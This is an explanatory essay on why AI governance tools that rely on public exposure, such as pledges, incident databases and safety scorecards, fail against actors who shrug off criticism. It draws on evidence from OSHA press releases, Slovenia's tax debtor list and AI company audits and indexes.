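# AI governance tools that rely on embarrassment, and why they fail against shameless actors

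## How public exposure is meant to change behaviour

AI governance is the mix of laws, institutions and informal pressures through which governments, companies and outside groups try to steer how people build and use artificial intelligence. Some of its tools carry penalties of their own, as when a regulator fines a company or a court orders it to stop. Many others, such as public pledges, tables of company grades and published lists of accidents, carry no penalty of their own and rely on making conduct public. These exposure tools assume that a company, government or minister will care enough about what other people learn about it to act differently.

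Much AI policy depends on the assumption that public exposure changes behaviour. Axios reported in *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) that the largest AI companies had weakened key safety commitments, and that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had replaced it with anything durable.

Exposure tools in AI come in four main kinds. A voluntary commitment is a public promise by a company with no legal penalty for breaking it. AI companies made a set of these to the White House in 2023, but according to *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), nobody created a mechanism to monitor whether they kept them. An incident database is a public collection of reports of harm or near-harm caused by AI systems. Anyone can submit a report to the AI Incident Database, whose organisers want developers to learn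 from past failures, much as the transport industry does. Audits and scorecards are outsiders' judgements of a company's practices. For the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a panel of seven experts graded nine companies using 37 indicators. In watchdog reports, campaigners compare a company's actions with its promises. The Midas Project, one such group, describes its method as public advocacy to "incentivize stronger self-governance".

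The people who run these tools do not always think of themselves as shaming anyone. "The purpose of this is not to shame anybody," Max Tegmark, the Future of Life Institute's president, said of the first index in IEEE Spectrum's *Leading AI Companies Get Lousy Grades on Safety* (2024). He may well be sincere, but a low grade with no fine behind it can change a company's behaviour in only two ways. Its staff may read the report, see a problem they had missed and fix it, or outsiders may read it and think worse of the company, and the company may care. The first works only if the company already wants to do better. Otherwise, any change depends on the second.

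### From naming to compliance

Naming and shaming means publicly identifying an actor as having broken a norm, so that disapproval makes it change. *Regulatory Shaming* (2019), by the legal scholar Sharon Yadin, defines the government version as the intentional publication, by an agency in the executive branch, of information about companies' misbehaviour in order to convey a negative moral message to the public and serve a regulatory purpose. Yadin includes breaches of voluntary standards of corporate responsibility as well as legal ones, and most AI safety promises are voluntary. Most of the AI tools above fall outside this definition because nonprofits, researchers and journalists run them, but they also rely on public disapproval, with less official credibility.

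In *Shaming and Compliance*, a research review, Judith van Erp divides the process into causal steps: naming, blaming, shaming and finally compliance. *Can Media Act as a Soft Regulator of Safe AI Development?* (Correia da Fonseca, Fernandes et al., 2025) mentions a case in which every step seems to have worked. In 2024, a Vox investigation uncovered contract clauses that stopped departing OpenAI employees from disparaging the company, and OpenAI removed the clauses after the media scrutiny that followed. Van Erp focuses on the many ways this sequence can fail.

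Naming requires somebody to detect an offence, attribute it to a particular actor and disclose it. With AI companies, detection is often the hard part because much of what matters happens internally. *Media and responsible AI governance* (Balabanova, Bashir and colleagues, 2025) models developers, regulators and the commentators who watch them, and finds that the cost of investigating is a key parameter in whether regulators regulate effectively and developers follow the rules. A breach is also hard to name when the promise was vague. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* reports that it was often unclear what a company had to do to satisfy those commitments. Naming can also harm an innocent target, and van Erp warns that a retraction does not easily repair the damage.

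Disclosure then has to reach an audience, a step van Erp calls "blaming", though it depends largely on attention. Audiences have more information than they can read. Newspapers often ignore press releases about small penalties, and it is hard to predict which offenders they will cover. Attention also fades. Van Erp reports that the US register of factories' toxic emissions lost some of its effect as the volume of published data grew and public interest dropped. An AI incident database with thousands of entries has the same problem, because each new entry is a little less likely to be news.

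Shaming proper begins when people who have heard the news condemn the actor and start to withdraw from it, so that it loses reputation and opportunities. Its effect depends heavily on whether the audience has leverage, meaning that it can hurt the actor by withdrawing something the actor needs, as customers, staff, investors, voters or suppliers can. Van Erp gives the example of FIFA, the international football federation. After FIFA was accused of corruption, Visa, Adidas and Coca-Cola threatened to end their sponsorship unless it reformed, which gave them leverage that football fans lacked. Van Erp calls some corporations "unshamable", especially those the general public barely knows. Companies in tobacco, weapons, gambling and offshore tax avoidance are in a related position, because the public already thinks badly of them and the people they deal with directly do not care as long as the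 business stays profitable.

Even real condemnation may not lead to compliance. Reform costs money, for equipment, training and extra staff, and a firm whose clients and investors have just left may be unable to pay for it. Other firms do something visible to improve their image but leave their conduct unchanged. How critics treat the offender also matters. Van Erp distinguishes stigmatising shaming, which casts the offender out, from reintegrative shaming, which condemns the act while expressing trust that the offender can do better. An offender with no way back into good standing has little reason to change. Van Erp's review favours reintegrative shaming, though one of the supporting studies, of Australian taxpayers, could establish only a correlation between feeling stigmatised and later evasion.

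### What makes disapproval bite

Two mechanisms are supposed to move an actor along this chain. The first is deterrence, in which the actor behaves well because it fears disapproval and the material losses that come with it. Van Erp states that shaming can produce compliance without any genuine shame, provided the offender recognises that it needs a reputation for compliance to function. The second is moral education. When a community condemns an act in public, it also tells its members what it considers right, and over time they come to hold the norm as their own. Moral education is slower and much harder to measure, but it also reaches people who were never the target, such as engineers at a rival company who had not thought of a practice as wrong until they saw someone criticised for it.

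Both mechanisms work only where the audience shares the norm and the offender values its standing with that audience. Van Erp borrows the phrase "community of conscience" for a setting in which members agree that the act does damage and offenders care about their reputations. Evidence that naming can work, from workplace-safety press releases to published tax debts, comes largely from roughly this kind of setting. According to Farnam Street's *The Positive Side of Shame*, which summarises a book by the environmental scholar Jennifer Jacquet, the transgressor must be sensitive to whoever is doing the shaming. Criticism over unethically produced meat should hurt an organic grocer far more than a fast-food chain, because the grocer accepts the standard and sells to people who hold it.

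AI safety meets these requirements unevenly. Most people agree that a chatbot should not encourage a suicide. It is much less clear that the public has any view on whether a company should finish a particular set of tests before releasing a model, so a report that the company skipped them may inform readers without angering them. A company can also have a poor reputation among safety researchers while its business customers remain satisfied. Criticism that reaches only the researchers looks like accountability to outsiders but does the company almost no harm.

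### Who counts as shameless

"Shameless" usually describes feelings, but outsiders cannot observe whether a company feels shame. Yadin avoids this problem by treating regulatory shaming as an external moral judgement of corporate activity that does not aim to make anyone feel ashamed. Shamelessness can also be defined externally. A shameless actor admits or shrugs off exposed conduct and continues it because exposure harms it less than stopping would. Outsiders can check the record for whether the facts came out, how the actor responded and whether the conduct continued. They have to infer the actor's motive from what it stood to gain and lose, and the inference is stronger when the actor has stated that motive itself.

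This definition of shamelessness is narrower than common usage. An essay in The Conversation describes shamelessness as a refusal to abide by agreed social rules, which includes twentieth-century liberation movements as well as politicians who will not apologise. The essay says that some rejections of shame do good. The wider definition is unhelpful for designing governance tools because it groups together several kinds of actor that resist exposure but need different treatment.

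An actor that spends money and effort hiding its conduct expects exposure to hurt. It is not shameless in that respect, so better detection is the right response. An actor that denies a charge concedes that the charge would matter if true, but its critics lack somebody with the authority to settle the facts. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* describes a dispute of this type. Critics said that a model OpenAI released in February 2026 should have triggered extra safeguards under the company's safety framework, its published policy on testing for severe dangers and responding to them. OpenAI answered that the wording was ambiguous. The critics disagreed, and no independent body existed to decide.

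Some actors dispute the norm on principle and explain why they think it is wrong. The proper reply to them is an argument or a law. An actor can also use principle as a cover for convenience, and a fair test is whether it keeps its position when doing so is against its interests. Careless actors are easier to deal with because they did not know or did not check, and they stop once someone tells them. Incident databases are probably most useful for careless actors.

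Of the behaviours that resemble breaking a promise, openly withdrawing it is the hardest to tell apart, and it is common in AI. Until February 2026, Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, committed the company not to train or deploy models until adequate safeguards existed. Anthropic then removed the pledge. Its chief scientist, quoted in Just Security, explained that unilateral commitments no longer made sense if competitors were "blazing ahead". Expert reviewers for the Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or voided pledges to pause, and complained of a "moving goalpost". That complaint may be fair, but it differs from a complaint about breach, because a company that publicly cancels a promise leaves its critics no broken promise to expose. They can still argue that it should have kept the pledge, but then they are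 arguing about what the norm should be.

Actors move between these categories. A company may deny an accusation for a year, lose the argument about the facts, and then carry on anyway. It meets the definition of a shameless actor only at that last stage.

### A simple model of when exposure works

The reasoning so far fits into one inequality. Suppose an actor gains g from some conduct, compared with behaving properly. Let p be the chance that the conduct comes to light, and R the reputational loss that follows, meaning what the actor loses because audiences with leverage think worse of it. Exposure may also set off an attached penalty L, a legal or commercial consequence that does not depend on the actor's embarrassment, such as a fine or the automatic end of a contract. Let q be the chance that someone actually imposes it. An actor that weighs only its expected gains and losses complies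 when

p × (R + q × L) > g

All the figures below are invented, and g is 10 in every row.

| Actor | p | R | L | q | Expected loss | Complies? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audiences care a good deal | 0.5 | 30 | 0 | – | 15 | Yes |
| Audiences hardly care | 0.5 | 4 | 0 | – | 2 | No |
| Audiences hardly care, detection certain | 1 | 4 | 0 | – | 4 | No |
| Audiences hardly care, penalty attached | 0.5 | 4 | 40 | 0.5 | 12 | Yes |
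| Audiences hardly care, penalty rarely imposed | 0.5 | 4 | 40 | 0.1 | 4 | No |

The row with certain detection matters most because it shows the largest possible expected loss. Since p is a probability and cannot exceed 1, the expected loss can never be larger than R + q × L, the actor's total loss once exposure happens. If that total is smaller than g, no amount of monitoring will change the decision, because more auditors, a fuller database and a sharper scorecard all work by raising p.

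Monitoring still matters in other cases. The actor with R = 30 complies only while the chance of exposure stays above one in three, so cutting the watchdog's budget could lead it to stop complying. Attaching a penalty also makes monitoring valuable again for the actor whose audiences hardly care. With L = 40 and q = 0.5, its bracket rises to 24, and it complies whenever p is above about 0.42. Better detection and real penalties therefore reinforce each other, and treating one as a low-cost substitute for the other is a mistake.

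Once the facts are public, p is 1, and stopping will not by itself restore the reputation the actor has already lost. The actor now compares the further gain from continuing with the further loss of reputation. Critics who expect a scandal to end a practice are assuming that this further part of R will be large. It is often small, because the audience has already made up its mind or moved on to something else.

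R is a sum over audiences, and its terms can differ in sign. Suppose a company loses 9 from exposure as customers and staff leave, but gains 5 from people who like what they see. R is then 4, the figure in the table. If the gain were 15, R would be −6, and further publicity, such as a scorecard, would make the conduct more attractive. Van Erp cites research in which deviance by Wall Street investment banks attracted clients, who took it as a sign of boldness. Some political supporters reward defiance in a similar way.

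The penalty term can also fail to deter, as the last row of the table shows. With R = 4 and p = 0.5, a penalty of 40 deters only if the probability of its being imposed is above 0.4. L can also be too small for the actor. Gallagher argues that this is true of the maximum penalty under SB 53, California's law on AI companies' safety frameworks, which is $1 million per violation in an industry where OpenAI was valued at $730 billion.

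The inequality treats R and L as independent, but they probably are not. Van Erp reports that formal litigation can generate publicity and so increase the reputational loss. Jacquet, by contrast, says shaming works best where formal punishment is missing, because people are angriest at an offender who would otherwise escape. Both could be true in different cases. The inequality also has no term for moral education, though its effects would appear over time as a larger R, once more people cared, or as a smaller g, once the actor's own staff found the conduct less appealing.

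A more elaborate model by Correia da Fonseca and colleagues supports the same conclusion. They simulated AI creators, who can pay extra to make a product safe, and users, who decide whether to adopt it. Users can adopt everything, refuse everything, follow careless media whose verdicts are random, or pay for careful media that judge a creator correctly with probability a. If every user follows the careful media, they adopt a safe creator's product with probability a and an unsafe creator's with probability 1 − a. Safety therefore raises a creator's expected income by (2a − 1) × b, where b is the creator's benefit from adoption, and it is profitable only if this gain exceeds its extra cost. With the study's values of a = 0.9 and b = 0.4, the extra cost must be below 0.32. In the simulations, where some users never check, safe development persisted only when its extra cost was below roughly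 0.25.

The simulated populations also tended to cycle. Careful media made products safer, so users stopped paying for information. Unsafe creators then exploited the trusting users, which made careful media worth paying for again. But from 38.6% of the starting points the researchers tried, the populations ended up with creators making only unsafe products and users refusing them all.

Correia da Fonseca and colleagues confined their model to harm that falls on the person using the product. A user whose health chatbot gives dangerous advice has a personal reason to leave, and the threat of leaving disciplines the creator. Someone harmed by a stranger's use of an AI tool is usually not a customer, so they can't put pressure on the creator by leaving. Similarly, several of the studies that van Erp reviews found that share prices fell after accounting fraud, which hurts shareholders, but not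 after environmental offences or human rights violations, which hurt other people. For harms of that sort, R can be close to zero even when nearly everyone who hears of them is appalled.

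## Workplace-safety press releases and published tax debts

Workplace accidents hurt a firm's own workers, who can bargain with it, join a union or quit. Naming and shaming should therefore work better on dangerous workplaces than on firms whose victims are strangers. Some of the best evidence that it works at all comes from the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which sets and enforces US workplace safety standards. OSHA and its state counterparts oversaw about 8 million workplaces but carried out only 75,000 inspections in 2016, so very few employers saw an inspector in any given year.

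In May 2009, OSHA's headquarters told most of its regional offices to issue a press release whenever an inspection ended in a penalty of at least $40,000, or $45,000 in some regions. The offices sent these releases, which described the violations and the fine, to local newspapers and trade publications. David Michaels, who ran the agency from 2009 to 2017, called this "regulation by shaming". The economist Matthew Johnson used the cutoff to measure the publicity's effect, and *Regulation by Shaming* (Johnson 2020) reports that it substantially improved safety at other workplaces.

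### How the cutoff isolates the effect of publicity

Johnson focused on penalties close to the cutoff because OSHA named the worst offenders, so comparing all named employers with all unnamed ones would mislead. A workplace with a $41,000 penalty is probably much like one with a $39,000 penalty, but only the first qualified for a press release. Johnson counted the violations that inspectors found over the next three years at other workplaces in the same industry within five kilometres of each. If inspectors found fewer violations near the $41,000 workplace, the press release is the most likely reason.

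The method would fail if anyone could choose which side of the cutoff a penalty fell on. OSHA had told only its own staff about the cutoff, so employers could not aim to stay under it, and inspectors calculated penalties by a set method. An earlier draft, Johnson's *Regulation by Shaming* (2017), found no bunching of penalties on either side. It also examined the years before 2009, when two OSHA regions already used a $40,000 cutoff. The neighbours of workplaces fined just above $40,000 improved in those two regions but not in the others, which suggests that the publicity, rather than the fine, led to the improvement.

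Regional offices followed the rule loosely. According to Johnson's *Online Appendix*, crossing the cutoff raised the chance of a press release by only 24 percentage points. Neighbours of workplaces just below the cutoff averaged 2.3 violations per inspection, and neighbours of those just above it had 0.40 fewer. Because only about a quarter of crossings produced an extra release, Johnson divides 0.40 by 0.24 and estimates that a release reduced violations by about 1.7 per inspection, or 73%. The margin of error is wide, and the true fall could plausibly be less than a fifth.

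Serious injuries fell as well. Johnson counted the inspections that OSHA opens after an accident kills a worker or puts three or more in hospital. In the 2017 draft, a penalty just above the cutoff led to 0.13 fewer of these inspections among neighbours over three years, a drop equal to 47% of the comparison group's average. Accidents this severe are rare, so the direction of the effect is more certain than its size.

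Edwin Foulke, who ran OSHA from 2006 to 2008, told the trade magazine Safety+Health for its article *Regulation by Shaming* that there were "too many variables" to credit press releases with a fall in injuries, and he doubted that any effect would last. Other influences on safety should be much the same on both sides of the cutoff, which largely answers his first objection. Johnson also found that neighbours still had fewer violations two to three years later.

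### Where 210 inspections comes from

Johnson concludes that OSHA would need 210 additional inspections to match the effect of one press release, and he explained the calculation to Safety+Health. In the three years after a typical release, OSHA inspects about 311 other workplaces in the same industry within 50 kilometres, and finds about 30% fewer violations at them. An ordinary inspection, according to a 2010 study, reduces later violations at the inspected workplace by 48%. One press release is therefore worth about

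311 × 0.30 ÷ 0.48 ≈ 194 inspections.

Johnson's figure of 210 presumably comes from unrounded inputs. The lower figure of 40, which van Erp repeats, comes from the 2017 draft and counts only neighbours within five kilometres.

The choice of 48% is cautious because it is the top of the draft's 28% to 48% range for the effect of an inspection. At 28%, one release would be worth about 333 inspections. But the comparison also favours press releases, because it counts improvements at hundreds of neighbouring workplaces for a release, and only those at the inspected workplace for an inspection. OSHA also cannot issue a release until it has inspected a workplace and imposed a large fine, so publicity can add to the effect of inspections but cannot replace them.

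### Why employers minded

After a press release, the kinds of violation it described fell by the same number as other violations, although the others fell by a smaller share because they were more common to begin with. This suggests that employers did not improve just because they learned from the news which rules OSHA was enforcing. If they had, they would have mainly fixed the kinds of violation that the press release described.

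Johnson's more persuasive evidence concerns unions. He split the results by how many workplaces in the county had a union and by whether the state had a right-to-work law, which weakens unions by letting workers covered by a union contract decline to pay dues. He also split them by the size of the main local newspaper, because small papers are more likely to cover a press release. The margins below are approximate 95% ranges calculated from his standard errors.

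| Workplaces in the same industry | Change in violations per inspection after a press release | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| Within 10 km, strong unions in the county | −1.8 | ±1.3 |
| Within 10 km, weak unions in the county | 0.0 | ±1.0 |
| Within 10 km, no right-to-work law | −1.7 | ±1.6 |
| Within 10 km, right-to-work law | +0.2 | ±0.5 |
| 5 to 50 km away, main newspaper serves few postcodes | −1.3 | ±0.8 |
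| 5 to 50 km away, main newspaper serves many postcodes | −0.4 | ±0.2 |

Johnson infers that employers improved safety because workers might otherwise demand higher pay or better conditions, or leave. Non-union employers in strongly unionised areas also have reason to worry that bad publicity could encourage their staff to form a union. This explanation is plausible, but the evidence is indirect. Johnson did not observe workers making demands, and he notes that right-to-work states may have other policies that favour employers. Business customers can also react. Duke's Sanford School of Public Policy reports that Starbucks dropped a flavouring manufacturer one week after an OSHA press release about it.

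If Johnson is right, the same press release can work in one county and do nothing in another. Employers have little to fear from informed workers who lack bargaining power, and workers may never hear the story if no newspaper picks it up. The American Economic Association's *Regulation by shaming* (2020) warns that the decline of unions and local news might weaken the tool. However, Johnson's data compare small newspapers with large ones, so any conclusion about towns that lose their paper altogether is an extrapolation. According to Johnson's study, the Trump administration had discontinued the policy by 2020.

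### Slovenia's list of tax debtors

OSHA had not named the neighbouring workplaces that improved, so they were apparently reacting to the prospect of being named next. Johnson's evidence on the named workplaces is weaker. They had fewer violations at later inspections, but when he left out inspections that followed a complaint, referral or accident, the difference could have been due to chance.

Slovenia's case makes it easier to separate the effect of threatened exposure from the effect of exposure itself. In November 2012 parliament passed a law under which the tax office would publish the names of all taxpayers with more than €5,000 of tax over 90 days late. The first list appeared in April 2013, so debtors had about four months to pay and stay off it.

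*Shaming for Tax Enforcement* (Dwenger and Treber, 2019) measures the effect of the threat by comparing companies according to the share of days in the eleven months before the law on which they would have qualified for the list. It assumes that companies with high and low shares would otherwise have followed the same trend. Among companies that would have qualified on some days but not all, the average share was 29.3%. For a company at that average, the threat reduced debt by 2.2% a month, or 8.5% over four months (1 − 0.978⁴ ≈ 0.085). The tax office collected about €54 million that it had been unable to get by its usual methods. The response was strongest in service industries, which sell more to consumers, and in industries that depend on the domestic market.

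Publication itself achieved much less. The list drew wide attention, with 874,301 page views on the tax office's website on the first day, in a country of about two million people. But the listed companies' debts fell by only a further 3.2%, or about €2.1 million, and the effect was limited to the first two weeks. Of the companies and individuals on the second list, 96% had also been on the first. Van Erp reports this figure as the share of the first list that reappeared, but it shows that the second list had few newcomers. The small fall in debt is better evidence that few of the original debtors paid.

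### Why the threat worked better than the list

Companies that cared about their names and had the money could pay before April to avoid publication, so many of those left on the list could not pay or did not care. Dwenger and Treber identified 207 companies that would have qualified for publication on more than 80% of days but not on all of them. These companies cut their average debt from over €80,000 to about €5,000, the threshold for publication. Another 2,886 companies would have qualified every day, and on average they did not respond. These companies were about four times as likely to be in insolvency proceedings.

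The first list covered 4,476 companies and other legal entities, which together owed €578 million, according to The Slovenia Times' *Tax Debtors*. The largest company debtors included a property developer, a builder and a takeover vehicle, all bankrupt, according to The Slovenia Times' *Constitutional Review of Tax Debtors Shame List?*. Being listed can make things worse for firms that are short of money, because banks and suppliers may treat it as a warning.

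Publication also weakens a debtor's incentive to pay, because the debtor has already lost some of its reputation. The Slovenian tax office tried to preserve the remaining incentive by dropping debtors from the next month's list if they paid, and by publishing the names as an image that search engines did not scan. Debtors who had underestimated how unpleasant being listed would be could still learn this from the first list, but they learned little from later ones.

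Publication still matters, since debtors would presumably stop believing a threat that nobody carried out. In the OSHA case, one employer's exposure made the threat real to its neighbours. Dwenger and Treber recommend warning debtors first, perhaps by letter, giving them time to pay, and taking them off the list as soon as they do. Greece's tax office and social-security fund issued such a warning in May 2025, telling debtors to pay or have their names published, according to ot.gr's *Greek Tax Authority Prepares to Name-and-Shame Debtors* (2025).

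### Large debts and weak norms

Even a credible threat of embarrassment may be too small to make people pay. For *Shaming Tax Delinquents* (2018), Perez-Truglia and Troiano sent letters to 34,334 people in three US states who together owed half a billion dollars in tax, and randomly varied what the letters said. Making the debts more visible led more people who owed less than $2,500 to pay, but had no significant effect on people who owed more. Reminders of financial penalties worked whatever the size of the debt. This fits the compliance inequality, because the gain from not paying $100,000 is a hundred times the gain from not paying $1,000, but the embarrassment probably isn't a hundred times greater. In Slovenia, debtors responded whatever the size of their debt, perhaps because the policy was new and the list grouped them by how much they owed.

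Publishing the names of people with larger tax debts may work if a penalty is attached. California publishes the names of its 500 largest tax debtors and threatens to suspend their licences. *Non-Monetary Sanctions as Tax Enforcement Tools* (Angaretis, Galle and colleagues, 2024) finds that this combination can be effective among people with high debts.

The effect of publicity also depends on a shared belief that people ought to pay their taxes. Norway has long made tax records public for the sake of open government, and in some places local groups sold printed lists of what residents paid. The records went online in 2001. Bø, Slemrod and Thoresen (2015), in *Taxes on the Internet*, found that business owners' reported income rose by about 3% more where this greatly increased access than where printed lists had already circulated widely.

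Van Erp reports that Greece publishes information about tax evaders every year but has not seen the same improvement as Norway, and cites scholars who blame low "tax morale", a weak sense of obligation to pay. The Greek evidence is thin because van Erp does not measure what Greeks would have paid without publication, and some Greek debtors may have been unable to pay, like many of those in Slovenia. Greece also singles out offenders, whereas Norway discloses everyone's income.

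### What stood behind the publicity

OSHA and the Slovenian tax office established the facts before publishing anything, so readers did not have to decide whom to believe. An OSHA inspector had visited the workplace and cited violations of specific standards, and the tax office had sent each debtor a reminder. Many AI exposure tools rely on weaker evidence. Anyone can submit a report to an incident database, and the experts who grade AI companies for a scorecard cannot compel a company to open its records.

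Both agencies also used legal penalties. Every employer above OSHA's cutoff faced a large fine, and Slovenian debtors still owed fines and interest of about 10.5% a year. Johnson compared workplaces with nearly identical fines, and Slovenia's other penalties did not change when the government began publishing the list of debtors. The two studies therefore measure what publicity adds to legal enforcement. They do not show what publicity would achieve alone, as it would have to under a voluntary AI commitment.

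The audience was also close to the offender and had leverage over it. A worker who read about a dangerous plant a few miles away could raise the same hazard with their own employer, and a Slovenian shop's customers could recognise its name on the list of tax debtors. By contrast, most people who read an AI company's safety grade do not work for the company, invest in it or buy enough from it that losing their business would matter.

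## Audits and scorecards that name AI companies

An audit of a single AI product can be almost as specific as an OSHA citation, because it attaches an error rate to a named company. The best-known early example is *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018), which tested software that labels photographed faces male or female. Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii were selling the tested versions in spring 2017. *Gender Shades* used 1,270 photographs of members of parliament from three African and three European countries, and sorted the faces by sex and by a skin-type scale that dermatologists use.

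Developers had mostly been testing their products on less varied collections of faces. In the two benchmarks that Buolamwini and Gebru examined, 79.6% and 86.2% of the people had lighter skin, so a product could score well overall and still fail often on darker faces. All three products did worst on darker-skinned women, misclassifying 21% to 35% of them, compared with at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men.

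In August 2018, six months after the first audit was published, *Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) tested the three companies' updated products on the same photographs. It also tested products from Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not named.

| Company | Darker-skinned women, 2017 | Darker-skinned women, 2018 | Lighter-skinned men, 2017 | Lighter-skinned men, 2018 | All faces, 2018 |
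|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.5% |
| Megvii | 34.5% | 4.1% | 0.8% | 0.5% | 1.6% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% | 0.3% | 0.3% | 4.4% |
| Amazon | not tested | 31.4% | not tested | 0.0% | 8.7% |
| Kairos | not tested | 22.5% | not tested | 0.0% | 6.6% |

The companies in the first audit had improved a great deal by 2018, while Amazon and Kairos had results that year much like the others' in 2017. If better technology had improved results across the industry, Amazon and Kairos should have benefited too. But nobody had tested those two in 2017, so their trend is unknown. The sample is also only five companies, and the researchers did not choose at random which ones to name. Johnson's study of OSHA press releases is much stronger in both sample size and selection.

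The timing supports the view that the audit had influence, since IBM released a new version in the month of publication and Microsoft followed in June. It is less certain how much the products improved outside the test. In IBM's own test, the new version's error rate for darker-skinned women was about 3.5%. Raji and Buolamwini measured 17.0%, but the two tests used different photographs and perhaps different settings.

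It is also unclear whether embarrassment prompted IBM and Microsoft to act. They may have learned of a fault they had not looked for, and the remedy, more varied training photographs, was cheap for companies of their size, so g in the compliance inequality was small. Raji and Buolamwini (2023), in *Actionable Auditing Revisited*, still wrote that "we struggle to understand the real-world impact of these audits".

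### Amazon's reply

Amazon disputed the findings. In January 2019 Matt Wood, an executive in its cloud business, argued that the researchers had tested facial analysis, which guesses attributes such as sex, rather than facial recognition, which matches a face against a database. He also said they had used an outdated version of the product, Rekognition, and that Amazon advised police to rely only on matches with at least 99% confidence.

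Wood had a point about the two tasks, because an error in guessing someone's sex does not tell you how often the software will match the wrong person. The advice about confidence was a weaker defence, because the sheriff's office in Washington County, Oregon, a Rekognition customer, told Gizmodo that it set no confidence threshold. The US standards agency NIST tested 189 face-recognition algorithms in 2019 and found that many misidentified Black and Asian people far more often than white people. Amazon had not submitted Rekognition, so the tests could not settle the argument.

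In May 2019, only about 2% of Amazon shareholder votes backed a proposal to stop selling Rekognition to governments. Amazon suspended police use of Rekognition for a year on 10 June 2020, sixteen days after a Minneapolis police officer murdered George Floyd and two days after IBM left the general facial-recognition business. Amazon's announcement said that Congress seemed ready to regulate and did not mention the audit. The audit gave campaigners numbers to quote, but the protests over Floyd's murder look like the immediate cause of the suspension.

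Amazon extended the suspension indefinitely in 2021. It covers police departments that compare faces in criminal investigations, with an exception for finding missing people. In January 2024 FedScoop reported that the Justice Department had listed an FBI project using Rekognition, and Amazon denied that this broke its promise. In 2023 IBM signed a £54.7 million contract for a British government biometrics system that includes face matching, and said the contract was consistent with its withdrawal. Microsoft announced in 2022 that it would stop offering software that guesses a person's sex from their face, the task that both audits had measured.

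### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which began at Stanford in 2023, measures how much AI companies tell the public about their main foundation model, a large model that developers can adapt to many uses. It has 100 yes-or-no indicators, worth one point each. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) describes the third round, in which 34 indicators concerned the resources used to build a model, 30 the model itself and 36 its use after release.

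Vague answers receive no points. When the researchers asked how OpenAI acquired its training data, the company listed public information, information from partners, and information from users and human trainers. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report* scores that answer zero. Two researchers score each indicator separately, and the company can then object or supply more information. In the third round, this chance to respond raised the average score by 9.7 points.

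The table gives the results for the nine companies that the researchers scored in both 2024 and 2025.

| Company | October 2023 | May 2024 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | – | 64 | 95 |
| Writer | – | 56 | 72 |
| AI21 Labs | 25 | 75 | 66 |
| Anthropic | 36 | 51 | 46 |
| Google | 40 | 47 | 41 |
| Amazon | 12 | 41 | 39 |
| OpenAI | 48 | 49 | 35 |
| Meta | 54 | 60 | 31 |
| Mistral | – | 55 | 18 |
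| Average of all companies in the round | 37 | 58 | 41 |

Much of the 17-point fall in the average score comes from a change in which companies Wan and colleagues scored, though they conclude from it that earlier progress has deteriorated. The nine companies in both of the last two rounds averaged 55 in 2024 and 49 in 2025, a drop of only six points. Newcomers did badly, with DeepSeek scoring 32, Alibaba 26, and xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney 14 each. The researchers also rewrote the test, keeping only nine indicators exactly the same and making several of the new ones stricter, so even six points may overstate the decline.

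Some companies clearly withdrew information. OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its source of computing power in 2024 but named no source in 2025. AI21 Labs stopped disclosing the size of its training data. Meta published a technical report on Llama 2 but none on Llama 4. The steep fall in Mistral's score is harder to interpret, because anyone could download its main 2024 model but not its main 2025 model.

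Mistral had also stopped preparing its own report for the index. In 2025, companies that wrote their own reports averaged 54, while those that left the work to the researchers averaged 25. A company can reveal facts that outsiders would not find, but companies willing to write a report are probably more open anyway.

In 2024, 14 of the 19 companies that the researchers approached submitted reports, but in 2025 only 7 of 23 did. Apple, Microsoft and Nvidia were among those that declined. Wan and colleagues do not say which company gave which excuse, but one said that it did not consider itself an AI developer, and another that its team was too busy. A third argued that this kind of transparency did not suit companies that sell to businesses, although the three top scorers, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, all sell to businesses.

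Companies that did engage often defended withholding information. For 27 indicators, Anthropic said the information was proprietary and that withholding it protected its competitive advantage. Google argued that figures for its computing power could help competitors or attackers work out its methods. Both companies admitted they were withholding information, and another low score would only repeat that. Their continued refusal resembles shamelessness, but they also gave reasons why they did not owe the public an answer.

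### The AI Safety Index

The AI Safety Index grades how companies manage danger as well as what they disclose. The Future of Life Institute collects public documents, test results and answers to a company survey, and gives them to a panel of experts. Reviewers grade only the domains they know well and decide how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averages the grades within each of six domains, then averages the domain scores, using the US scale from 4.0 for an A to 0 for an F. It keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders cannot see how much the reviewers disagreed.

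| Company | December 2024 | July 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C (2.13) | C+ (2.64) | C+ (2.67) | C+ (2.66) |
| OpenAI | D+ (1.32) | C (2.10) | C+ (2.31) | C (2.28) |
| Google DeepMind | D+ (1.55) | C− (1.76) | C (2.08) | C (2.01) |
| Meta | F (0.65) | D (1.06) | D (1.10) | D+ (1.32) |
| Z.ai, formerly Zhipu AI | D (1.11) | F (0.62) | D (1.12) | D− (0.88) |
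| Alibaba Cloud | – | – | D− (0.98) | D− (0.87) |
| xAI | D− (0.75) | D (1.23) | D (1.17) | F (0.65) |
| DeepSeek | – | F (0.37) | D (1.02) | F (0.47) |
| Mistral | – | – | – | F (0.33) |

The three leaders improved during the first year and have barely moved since. Between the last two rounds, Meta was the only one of eight companies whose score rose. Some changes are too small to mean anything. OpenAI, for example, lost its C+ over 0.03 points in a round with two new indicators and a new panel member. DeepSeek went from an F to a D and back within a year. It may have become safer and then reversed course, but changes in the evidence or the grading seem more likely.

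xAI's fall is larger and easier to explain. Reviewers found no evidence of a meaningful safety team, and failed the company on the harm its products were already doing. It also left the institute's survey unanswered for the first time since the index began. Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Mistral did not answer it either.

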